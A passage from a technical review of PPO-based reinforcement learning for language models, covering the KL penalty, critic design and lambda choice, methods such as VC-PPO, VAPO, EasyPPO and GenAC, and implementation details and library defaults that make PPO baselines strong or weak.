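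Without the KL penalty, the objective ranks policies only by reward, so, as Pan and colleagues note, a policy that always gives the same correct solution is just as good as one that varies. With the penalty and a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy produces correct solutions in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Removing the penalty also leaves nothing in the objective to protect language, tone or skills outside the training tasks.

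There is less direct evidence than one might expect that training without the KL penalty does harm. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) mentions incoherent or irrelevant output only as a risk. The Ling Team reported that Ring-1T sometimes confused its own identity and mixed languages, and blamed impure data and insufficient regularization, a term that includes the KL penalty. They did not test this explanation by training a second model with the penalty. Whether the penalty also improves the true reward, beyond keeping the policy close to the reference, is a separate question about reward over-optimisation.

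A middle course is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time. Zhang and colleagues did this so that the policy could move a long way in stages. The penalty then limits drift within each stage but no longer limits total drift.

Dropping the penalty also makes drift easier to overlook, because a run that never loads the reference model does not compute the policy's divergence from it. Someone would have to measure that separately.

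## The value model and how it assigns credit to tokens

PPO uses a value model, or critic, to compute the advantages, which set the direction of each policy update. The clip and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. Much of PPO's trouble with long reasoning tasks came from the value model, and researchers have proposed several fixes since 2025.

### What a baseline does

Suppose a policy picks token A or token B with equal probability, and a single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. A leads to a reward of 1.0 and B to a reward of 0.8. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. Multiplying by the reward gives an update of 0.5 or −0.4. The average update, 0.05, makes A more likely, but half of the samples make B more likely, and each individual update is eight or ten times the size of the average.

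If we subtract 0.9 from both rewards, sampling A gives 0.1 × 0.5 and sampling B gives −0.1 × −0.5. Every sample now pushes towards A by exactly 0.05, which is the same average as before but without the noise.

The number subtracted is a baseline, and its effect on the average gradient is always zero. For a baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the text so far,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

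because the probabilities always add up to 1. A badly wrong baseline leaves more noise, but it does not bias the gradient. The proof fails if $b$ also depends on the token that the policy picks, since $b$ then no longer comes out of the sum.

A natural baseline is the average final reward over all the ways the policy might continue from the text so far. The critic learns to predict that average at every position.

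### One-step errors and lambda

PPO usually turns the critic's predictions into advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from 2015. It starts from one-step errors. With no discount, the one-step error of token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before the token, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction after it, and $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with it. In the simplest case $r_t$ is zero until the last token, after which there is nothing left to predict. The advantage adds up the token's own error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ (lambda) at each step:

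$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Take a response of four tokens that earns a final reward of 1:

| Token | Prediction before it | One-step error | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

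The advantages are easiest to calculate backward from the last token. With $\lambda = 0.5$, token 4 has an advantage of 0.2, token 3 has 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, token 2 has −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and token 1 has 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token.

The critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after token 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the token's advantage would be the one-step error, −0.2, and training would make the token less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is 0.4 because the response eventually succeeded. If the critic was right, token 2 was a mistake that later tokens repaired, and a small $\lambda$ correctly makes it less likely. But if the true chance of success after token 2 was 0.7, a small $\lambda$ makes a good token less likely because of the critic's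 error.

Setting lambda to 1 avoids bias from the critic's errors because the critic then serves only as a baseline. However, it makes the advantage estimates noisier, since each one depends on the random sampling of all later tokens. A smaller lambda gives less weight to temporal-difference errors at distant tokens and relies instead on the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

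In many implementations, $\lambda$ also affects how the critic learns, because the critic's training target for each token is its old prediction plus the advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, that target is the final reward, which is 1 for every token here. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the four targets are 0.625, 0.65, 0.9 and 1, because the first three are partly based on the critic's own earlier predictions.

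### What long responses did to standard PPO

The usual lambda of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. With this lambda, the final reward in a 48-token summary like those of Stiennon and colleagues would still reach the first token with a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or about 0.09. The weight falls to 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens and to about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000 tokens.

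This would do no harm with a perfect critic, because its predictions would already reflect the rewards to come. But the standard recipe uses the same lambda for the critic's targets, so the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions. Information about the reward reaches early tokens only over many rounds of training, and any errors in the predictions spread back with it.

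*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe failure of credit assignment. The ByteDance team used ordinary PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mainly on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The responses soon became much shorter, and the model scored only 5.6% on AIME problems. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, the pressure to write less had to come from the advantages.

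The team traced part of the problem to how they had initialized the critic. Following common practice, they had started it as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones low, so the critic's predictions rose as each response went on. Each rise counts as a positive one-step error, so early tokens got inflated advantages and the policy drifted towards short responses.

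Their repaired version, VC-PPO, makes two changes. It first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, using the final rewards as targets. During the main training it then uses a lambda of 1 for the critic's targets and a separate, smaller lambda for the policy's advantages. These are the AIME scores with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, lambda 0.95 for both networks | 5.6 |
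| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 1 | 29.4 |

With a lambda of 1, the critic is only a baseline, and VC-PPO did worse than GRPO, which has no critic. VC-PPO overtook GRPO only when the advantages included the critic's later predictions, so bootstrapping helped in this experiment. The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 30.1% with 100 steps of critic pretraining, 20.6% with 50, and 25.1% with 150, where the team suspected overfitting.

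With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME, whose problems are like those in the training data, while GRPO scored 38.9%. But VC-PPO did slightly worse than GRPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 48.8% to GRPO's 49.4%, and the two scored almost the same on Codeforces programming problems.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a policy can use a critic trained with a different lambda without adding bias. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction just before the token, which acts as a baseline and so adds no bias. Later predictions depend on the token the policy chose, so their errors bias the gradient when lambda is below 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* also states that the advantages are biased unless the critic is exact at every point the policy visits.

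### Matching lambda to the length of the response

A fixed lambda of 0.95 has the same reach in every response. Its weights add up to 20, so each advantage depends mostly on the next few dozen tokens, whether the response has 200 tokens or 20,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let the policy's lambda grow with the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, lambda is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights add up to $\alpha l$, or 5% of the response's length $l$.

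With $\alpha = 0.05$, this rule carries almost none of the final reward directly back to the early tokens. The weight of the last one-step error in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length, which is about 2 in a billion at this setting. Early tokens still get their credit almost entirely from the critic's predictions. That can work because VAPO keeps VC-PPO's other fixes, so the critic has learned from final rewards. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses the same rule with $\alpha = 0.4$, which raises the weight to about 0.08.

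VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. The team trained a Qwen2.5-32B model with all seven and then with each one removed. The scores are for AIME 2024:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| without critic pretraining | 11 |
| without separate lambdas | 33 |
| without length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| without the wider upper clip limit | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
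| without an extra loss that imitates correct responses | 54 |
| without several responses per prompt | 55 |

Three repeat runs all peaked at 60 or 61, so the larger drops are probably not due to chance. Two of the three critic repairs account for the two largest drops. The drops add up to 123 points, but the total gain over PPO is only 55, so the changes depend on one another and the drops don't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

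VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes partly from its imitation loss, which DAPO lacked, so it doesn't measure the value of the critic alone. Both methods used the wider clip limit, equal token weights and groups of responses. Without the imitation loss, VAPO scored 54, four points ahead of DAPO. This is a closer comparison, though the recipes differ in other details as well. VAPO also reached DAPO's score in 60% of the update steps.

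### Which responses the critic learns from

Training runs limit response length, so some responses are cut off before they give an answer. Their low reward may be a poor measure of the reasoning up to that point, so GRPO-style training often leaves them out of the update. PPO updates two networks, the policy and the value model, and *EasyPPO* shows that leaving cut-off responses out of both updates changes the policy's objective.

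A policy can have a higher average reward on its finished responses and still be much worse overall. Suppose cut-off responses get a reward of 0. A policy that finishes 80% of its responses and averages 0.5 on those has an overall average of 0.4. A policy that finishes only 20% of its responses and averages 0.9 on those has an overall average of 0.18.

A critic that trains only on finished responses learns that conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, where $C$ means that the response was finished. Treating the whole response $y$ as one action, the average is a ratio:

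$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)R(y)}{\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)}$$

The rule for differentiating a ratio gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - V)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid C\right], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

Ignoring the clip and the KL penalty, the right-hand side is the PPO update with cut-off responses excluded from the training of both networks. Training therefore raises the reward of finished responses but does not directly increase how many responses finish.

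The repair is to keep the cut-off responses in the critic's training and drop them only from the policy's. The critic then predicts the overall average, and the update gains a second term:

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\right)\nabla \log P(C)$$

For the first policy above, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is positive, so this term raises the probability $P(C)$ of finishing. Filtering both networks makes a finished response with a reward of 0.45 less likely, because the average for finished responses is 0.5, but filtering only the policy makes it more likely, because the overall average is 0.4.

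The derivation assumes an accurate critic and does not apply exactly to token-level advantages, but the experimental results matched it. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both networks' updates, the reward of finished responses rose while the share of cut-off responses approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best, but the reward still dropped sharply around step 160.

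*EasyPPO* attributes part of the remaining instability to prompts whose rewards vary a lot. Even when the critic correctly predicts a prompt's average reward, individual rewards differ from it, and these differences produce gradients. With correct predictions for both prompts, one whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 has nine times the expected squared gradient of one with a standard deviation of 0.1, other things being equal. The method divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four smaller ones, so that fewer responses are affected when an extreme gradient triggers the cap on gradient size.

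The method samples 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate the standard deviations. It therefore loses one of the main advantages of using a critic, which is needing only one response per prompt.

The team compared five methods on FrontierCS (programming problems with graded scores), AIME 2024, and Search-R1 (questions that a model answers with the help of a search engine). The table gives each method's best validation score:

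| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, with only the policy's updates filtered | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with a critic that predicts a spread of rewards | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The relative gains over PPO are 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%, or 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. These figures come from one run per method and task, so the AIME gain in particular could be chance. The evidence on stability is better. On FrontierCS, the team repeated EasyPPO and the method with only the policy filter, using three different starting critics. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with only the policy filter did.

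These gains do not measure how much filtering both networks hurts performance, because the PPO baseline filtered nothing. That baseline was fairly strong, with a critic warm-up of 30 steps and a lambda of 1. VAPO did worse than this PPO on two of the three tasks, which suggests that its recipe needs retuning for a new model or task. The comparison included no method without a critic, so it cannot show whether a stable critic is worth having.

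### Keeping the critic's output and the advantages in scale

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* starts from PPO with a lambda of 1 and makes six changes, one at a time. The test bed is the same set of 1,460 solvable mathematics problems that Qi and colleagues used for DPPO, with AIME 2025 as a held-out check. The paper presents most results as curves:

| Change | Result in the small test |
|---|---|
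| DPPO in place of PPO's clip | Stable with a lambda of 1, unstable with 0.99 |
| Predictions confined to the range of the reward | Stable with a lambda of 0.99 as well |
| Final reward as the critic's target | Steadier and faster training |
| No normalisation of advantages | Similar training reward, better held-out accuracy |
| Reference answer shown to the critic | Faster training, but held-out accuracy peaked early |
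| Length-dependent lambda for the policy | Faster than a lambda of 1, less overfitting than 0.99 |

The change to the critic's range is simple. If every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward must lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary critic can output any number, and here it did go outside that range. The fix passes the raw output $z$ through $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$, which maps 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 and keeps the result strictly between 0 and 1.

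The change of target showed that explained variance, which engineers often use to check a critic, can be misleading. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of its targets, and a value near 1 normally indicates a good fit. With bootstrapped targets, it rose quickly towards 1 while policy training remained unstable. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could fit them closely without predicting the actual rewards well.

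Normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Near the end of training, most advantages should be tiny. If their standard deviation is 0.01, normalisation turns an estimation error of 0.01 into an advantage of 1, so the updates to the policy stay large even when it has little left to learn. Subtracting the mean can also make a small positive advantage negative.

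The larger tests compared the full recipe with two baselines. One baseline used a critic with VC-PPO's separate lambdas and VAPO's length rule, but left the critic's predictions unbounded and normalised the advantages. The other had no critic and compared 16 responses per prompt. All three methods used DPPO's limit on updates and the same total number of responses, so differences in their results mostly reflect how each estimates advantages.

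On about 40,300 mathematics problems, the new recipe beat both baselines with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With two 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, it beat the group method on one and matched it on the other, while the older critic recipe stopped improving after 100 steps on one of them. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, the new recipe learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up. The comparison uses equal numbers of responses but leaves out the critic's own computation and memory.

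### What the critic reads and writes

The critic is not needed after training, so it can use information that the policy never sees, such as the reference answer. This does not bias the baseline, because the prompt already determines the reference answer. The true average reward stays the same and only becomes easier for the critic to predict.

Whether giving the critic extra information helps the policy depends on the data. In the small test in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, it sped up training but made overfitting worse. On the 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answer sped up training and raised AIME 2025 accuracy. Full solutions helped modestly, though they existed for only about 7,300 of the problems. With rubric-based rewards, showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

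*Bringing Value Models Back* changes what the critic outputs. An ordinary critic processes the text once and outputs a number. The paper first tested whether larger critics of this kind predict better. Critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict how well a frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy would do on mathematics problems. Each critic size had its own learning rate and amount of training, and was trained with ten different random seeds. The test set had 14,190 partial responses, and the average result of 16 continuations from each one served as its true value.

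Critics of all sizes ended with similar error, which is unusual because language models normally improve as they grow. At every size, the error varied sharply between random seeds.

The alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that reasons in text before giving a score from 0 to 10. It scores the response after each segment of about 120 tokens, and its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. These reasoning critics had lower error at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. When picking the best of eight possible continuations, the reasoning critic was right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Reasoning alone was not enough, as GPT-5, given the same prompt but not trained on this policy's results, had more than twice the trained critic's squared error. This is probably because a critic's scores have to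 reflect what this particular policy can do.

The paper also gives a theoretical explanation. A transformer that reads a text once performs a fixed number of layers of computation. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values, under a widely held assumption, no such network can keep computing as the problem grows, although a network that writes out intermediate steps can. This is suggestive at most, because nobody has shown that predicting success on a mathematics problem is that hard. The theory also concerns how difficulty grows with input size, so it does not predict that critics of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters will do equally well on responses of ordinary length.

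The improvement in the policy was small. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC scored 51.90% in a single run. VC-PPO averaged 50.85% over three runs, with a best of 51.23%, and GRPO averaged 49.96%. Most of GenAC's lead came from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and VC-PPO's average was slightly higher on three of the other four. GenAC also needed about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, while GRPO needed about 0.6 times as much.

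The gain may be small partly because GenAC used a lambda of 1. In one of the paper's examples, the critic predicts 0.6 after a correct opening and 0.1 after the next step, which wrongly dismisses a valid solution. With a final reward of 0 and a lambda of 1, that step gets an advantage of −0.6 before normalisation, but so does a correct step that starts from a prediction of 0.6. A smaller lambda would give the two steps different advantages, at the risk of passing on the critic's errors.

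### A weak method or a badly trained one

There is strong evidence that poor training of the critic caused PPO's collapses. VC-PPO raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9% without changing the critic's architecture, and later recipes kept training stable where ordinary critics failed. *VRPO* (2026) reports that training with a critic redesigned to filter out reward noise beat both PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions.

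However, these fixes do not yet give a reliable way to train the critic. Critic pretraining was essential in *VAPO*, but *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found no benefit from a critic warm-up in a small test. VAPO also performed poorly in *EasyPPO*'s comparison. Much of the evidence comes from a single run per setting. The critic's need for careful, task-specific fixes is a practical weakness, even if the idea behind it is sound.

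The main evidence that ordinary critics are inherently weak is GenAC's scaling test. The critics in that test were trained on Monte Carlo targets with tuned learning rates, so the failures that VC-PPO diagnosed do not explain the result. But the test covered only one policy and one subject, and the critics had ordinary linear outputs. Bounding their predictions might reduce the error or the variation between seeds.

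Wang, Li and colleagues, in *SPPO*, are pessimistic about token-level credit over long reasoning and apply PPO to whole responses instead. A critic may also add less than the usual argument assumes. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic already passes some credit back to earlier tokens through the transformer's attention. With discrete tokens this signal is only approximate, and their bound on the error is smaller when the policy is more certain of each next token.

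Both explanations can be true. Bad training explains the collapses well. Limited accuracy could explain why a stable critic often does only slightly better than group averages, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

The critic's memory use and training time are easier to reduce than its errors. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate critic network and computes the value from the policy, as the difference between the policy's scores for two reserved tokens. On two benchmarks for multi-turn agents, the method matched PPO's success rate with 24.8% less peak memory and 23.1% less time per iteration.

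## Settings that make a PPO baseline strong or weak

Two PPO training runs can differ in much more than the critic. The open-source training libraries TRL and verl both set PPO's clip range to 0.2 by default. But Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation page lists a default KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 for TRL, while verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists the penalty as off by default. A new method that beats PPO in one library may not beat it in the other.

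### Code details behind PPO's early lead

The best evidence that such details matter comes from simulated robots. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original paper left out or barely described. They include scaled rewards, a clip on the critic's updates and a learning rate that falls during training. None of them depends on PPO's clipped objective, so the team added them to TRPO, PPO's predecessor, as well. The table gives average rewards, with at least 80 trained agents behind each figure:

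| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The additions alone raise TRPO's score by 259, 423 and 444 points, about half of PPO's lead on Walker, 90% of it on Hopper and twice the lead on Humanoid. However, the team searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO, while PPO kept the fixed combination from OpenAI's code. That search may partly explain why TRPO with the additions beats PPO on Humanoid.

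The team also removed the clip and kept the additions. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, higher on each than PPO with the clip but without the additions. The search had chosen learning rates for it that were five to seven and a half times smaller than standard PPO's, and the smaller steps probably had some of the same effect as the clip.

### OpenAI's summarisation work, repeated in the open

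The most careful replication for language models is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024). They rebuilt from scratch the summarisation pipeline that Stiennon and colleagues had developed at OpenAI, and listed more than 20 details that the result depends on. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, at every stage, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one at each stage.

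The larger models did better, as in the original work. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's 61% came from human judges, so it is not comparable with the 80% figure. PPO also produced longer summaries than SFT, and its win rate rose with length, but it still beat SFT when the team compared summaries of similar relative length.

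Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed, although all four used the same code and settings with different seeds. The failed runs reached a KL divergence from the SFT model of about 50 and 85, and they wrote long strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, even though they had higher training reward than the other runs. Training a single 1-billion-parameter baseline could therefore have produced either a working model or a broken one.

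### Errors that distort the update

Some settings, such as disabling dropout, matter because PPO computes the wrong quantity without them. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each pass, which can reduce overfitting in ordinary training. But PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability at sampling. If dropout makes that probability 0.50 on one pass and 0.62 on the next, the ratio is 1.24 before training has changed anything, and clipping prevents any update for a token with a positive advantage. The same noise makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled dropout.

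The token that marks the end of a text causes two problems. First, many programs also use it to pad short texts to a common length during training. SFT ignores padding, so in these programs it also ignores the real end token, and the model may never learn to stop. Second, the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end token. In one example, its scores fell as low as −7 at earlier tokens, while the score at the end was 0.65.

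A response without an end token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed score of −1. This works because they shifted the reward model's scores so that human summaries averaged 0. If ordinary responses scored around −4, a fixed −1 would reward the policy for never finishing. TRL uses the same name, the "EOS trick", for a different rule that subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished response that scored 3 gets 2 in TRL but −1 under the original rule.

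The probability ratio is also wrong if sampling and training assign different probabilities to the same token. IcePop's developers found that using separate engines for generation and training can cause this, but ordinary settings can too. For instance, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes PPO runs that sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability. This raises each remaining token's probability by up to 11%, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one PPO trains.

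Rounding can add further errors. Many systems store numbers as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a log-probability of −20, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step changes the probability ratio by 13%. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, saw ratios above one million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and switched PPO to 32-bit numbers.

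They also found that some combinations of TRL and a LoRA library silently froze LoRA's add-on matrices. The program generated responses and computed losses as usual, but the policy never changed, so any method that learned something would have beaten this PPO baseline.

A weak SFT model can make PPO look ineffective even when the implementation is correct. After the repairs, PPO significantly raised the reward in only three of Haque and colleagues' 15 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly lowered it in one. The larger gains all came from SFT models that were already fluent.

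### Scaling, constraints and warning signs

The errors above have clear fixes, but other choices need experiments. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports many such experiments, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With ordinary PPO, the losses settled and the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses better.

Three other measurements gave warning of the failure: the KL divergence from the SFT model shifted markedly, the responses grew longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so a fall on the policy's own responses means that the policy now assigns them high probability, often because it repeats a few patterns. All three measurements are easy to log, but none proves failure by itself, since a good policy also drifts from the SFT model and may have reason to write more.

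The team then tried out common changes to PPO:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | More stable at first, but signs of collapse remained |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar effect, harder to tune |
| Token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable for much longer |
| Bonus for high entropy | Could stabilise training, but a 10% change in one threshold broke it |
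| Different clip ranges for the probability ratio | Little effect |
| Starting the critic from the SFT model instead of the reward model | Similar results in the end |
| Training the critic before the policy | More stable |
| Skipping SFT | Severe loss of language ability |

Some changes conflicted when the team combined them, particularly changes to the advantages and the critic's loss, so testing settings one at a time can be misleading. The first row also contradicts the robotics results, where PPO needed scaled rewards, among other additions, to get its best scores. The general lesson from robotics applies to language models better than the list of helpful details does.

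The resulting recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, and trains the critic before the policy starts to change. It also limits the size of gradients, clips the critic's loss, reuses few old responses and mixes in some pretraining text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that PPO-max improved on the SFT model, but they don't measure any advantage over ordinary PPO. The team says it focused mainly on stability, not final performance.

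Normalising the reward can also change the strength of the KL penalty. PPO-max normalises the reward before adding the penalty. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2, normalisation halves them, and a coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.1 on the original scale. The same coefficient can therefore penalise drift quite differently in two papers.

Huang and colleagues tested a related step, reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It lowered the win rate and shortened the summaries. Models with and without it did about equally well at equal length, so the lower win rate was mostly due to the shorter summaries. Huang and colleagues also normalised advantages, which Xu and colleagues (2024), comparing PPO with DPO, counted among PPO's three key settings, along with large batches and a slowly updated reference model.

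Papers disagree about whether to initialize the critic from the reward model. Huang and colleagues recommend it, *Secrets of RLHF* found that it made little difference in the end, and the VC-PPO team blamed it for part of PPO's collapse on long reasoning tasks. Response length may explain the disagreement. A critic initialized this way inherits the reward model's low scores for unfinished text, which do less damage over 53 tokens than over thousands. Training the critic before the policy can correct these scores.

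Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reused many of these details to train with verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training language models. They normalised advantages, switched off dropout, and found that starting the critic from a general reward model worked best. They kept a lambda of 0.95, a clip range of 0.2 and four updates per batch, but cut the learning rate to $3\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of Huang and colleagues' value. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a response without an end token lost 10. They tried four KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1.

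### Learning rate, batch size and passes

The learning rate sets the size of each update. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, a higher rate raised PPO's accuracy sooner, but the accuracy then fluctuated more and entropy fell faster. A learning rate that looks best in a short experiment may therefore do badly in a longer run.

Published PPO settings vary widely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for an 8-billion-parameter model, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used $10^{-6}$, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used $10^{-5}$, 20 times the lowest value. Their batch sizes were 32, 128 and 64 respectively, while the replication by Huang and colleagues used 512. KL coefficients ranged from 0.001 in *Alignment Tampering* to 0.05 in the replication. Some of this spread is justified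 because the models and tasks differ, but all of these papers call their method PPO.

Larger batches make each update less noisy. If the responses are independent, the random error in the average gradient shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 512 responses has a quarter of the error of a batch of 32. Batch size can also change which method performs better, as in Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO with GRPO.

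The number of passes is how many times training goes through each batch. Huang and colleagues made four updates on every 512 responses, or about 7,800 over a million responses. More passes extract more learning from each response but move the policy further from the one that generated it. With a single update per batch, the clip has no effect, so PPO reduces to a plain policy gradient with a critic. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes a PPO baseline with one pass per batch, so its clip can have an effect only if that pass contains several updates.

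### What the libraries run in 2026

TRL's PPO trainer follows Huang and colleagues' implementation and keeps most of their settings, including the learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, the four passes and a lambda of 0.95. Its default response length is 53 tokens, the limit they used for Reddit summaries. Reward whitening and the penalty for a missing end token are both off by default, although the documentation recommends the penalty. In Hugging Face's own test with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's summaries.

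These defaults are a reasonable start for short summaries but a poor baseline for long reasoning, where PPO with a lambda of 0.95 for both the policy and value networks collapsed in the VC-PPO experiments. The trainer is also in the experimental part of TRL.

verl leaves out the KL penalty and also changes the clip. Standard PPO sets no limit on the objective when a token did worse than expected but has become much more likely. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the token's term is −5. By default, verl caps the ratio at 3 in this case, so the term becomes −3 and its gradient is zero. This avoids extreme updates, but it also leaves the largest mistakes uncorrected in that batch.

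New training methods rarely become library defaults. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced 1,598 papers that proposed general training methods for language models through seven open-source libraries. Only 37 of the methods reached any library, and one became an unconditional default. TRL does correct for mismatched probabilities by default when a separate engine, vLLM, generates the responses, but its PPO trainer has no setting for vLLM, so the PPO baseline doesn't get this correction. Anyone who runs a library's PPO unchanged may be testing a new method against a recipe that is several years old.

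### How unequal tuning produces a win

Suppose two methods are equally good, and different settings of either one give normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. A team that tries 20 settings of its new method and keeps the best can expect a score of about 55.6. A single run of the baseline scores 50 on average, so the new method appears to win by more than five points although it is no better. Trying five settings of the baseline would raise its expected best score to 53.5.

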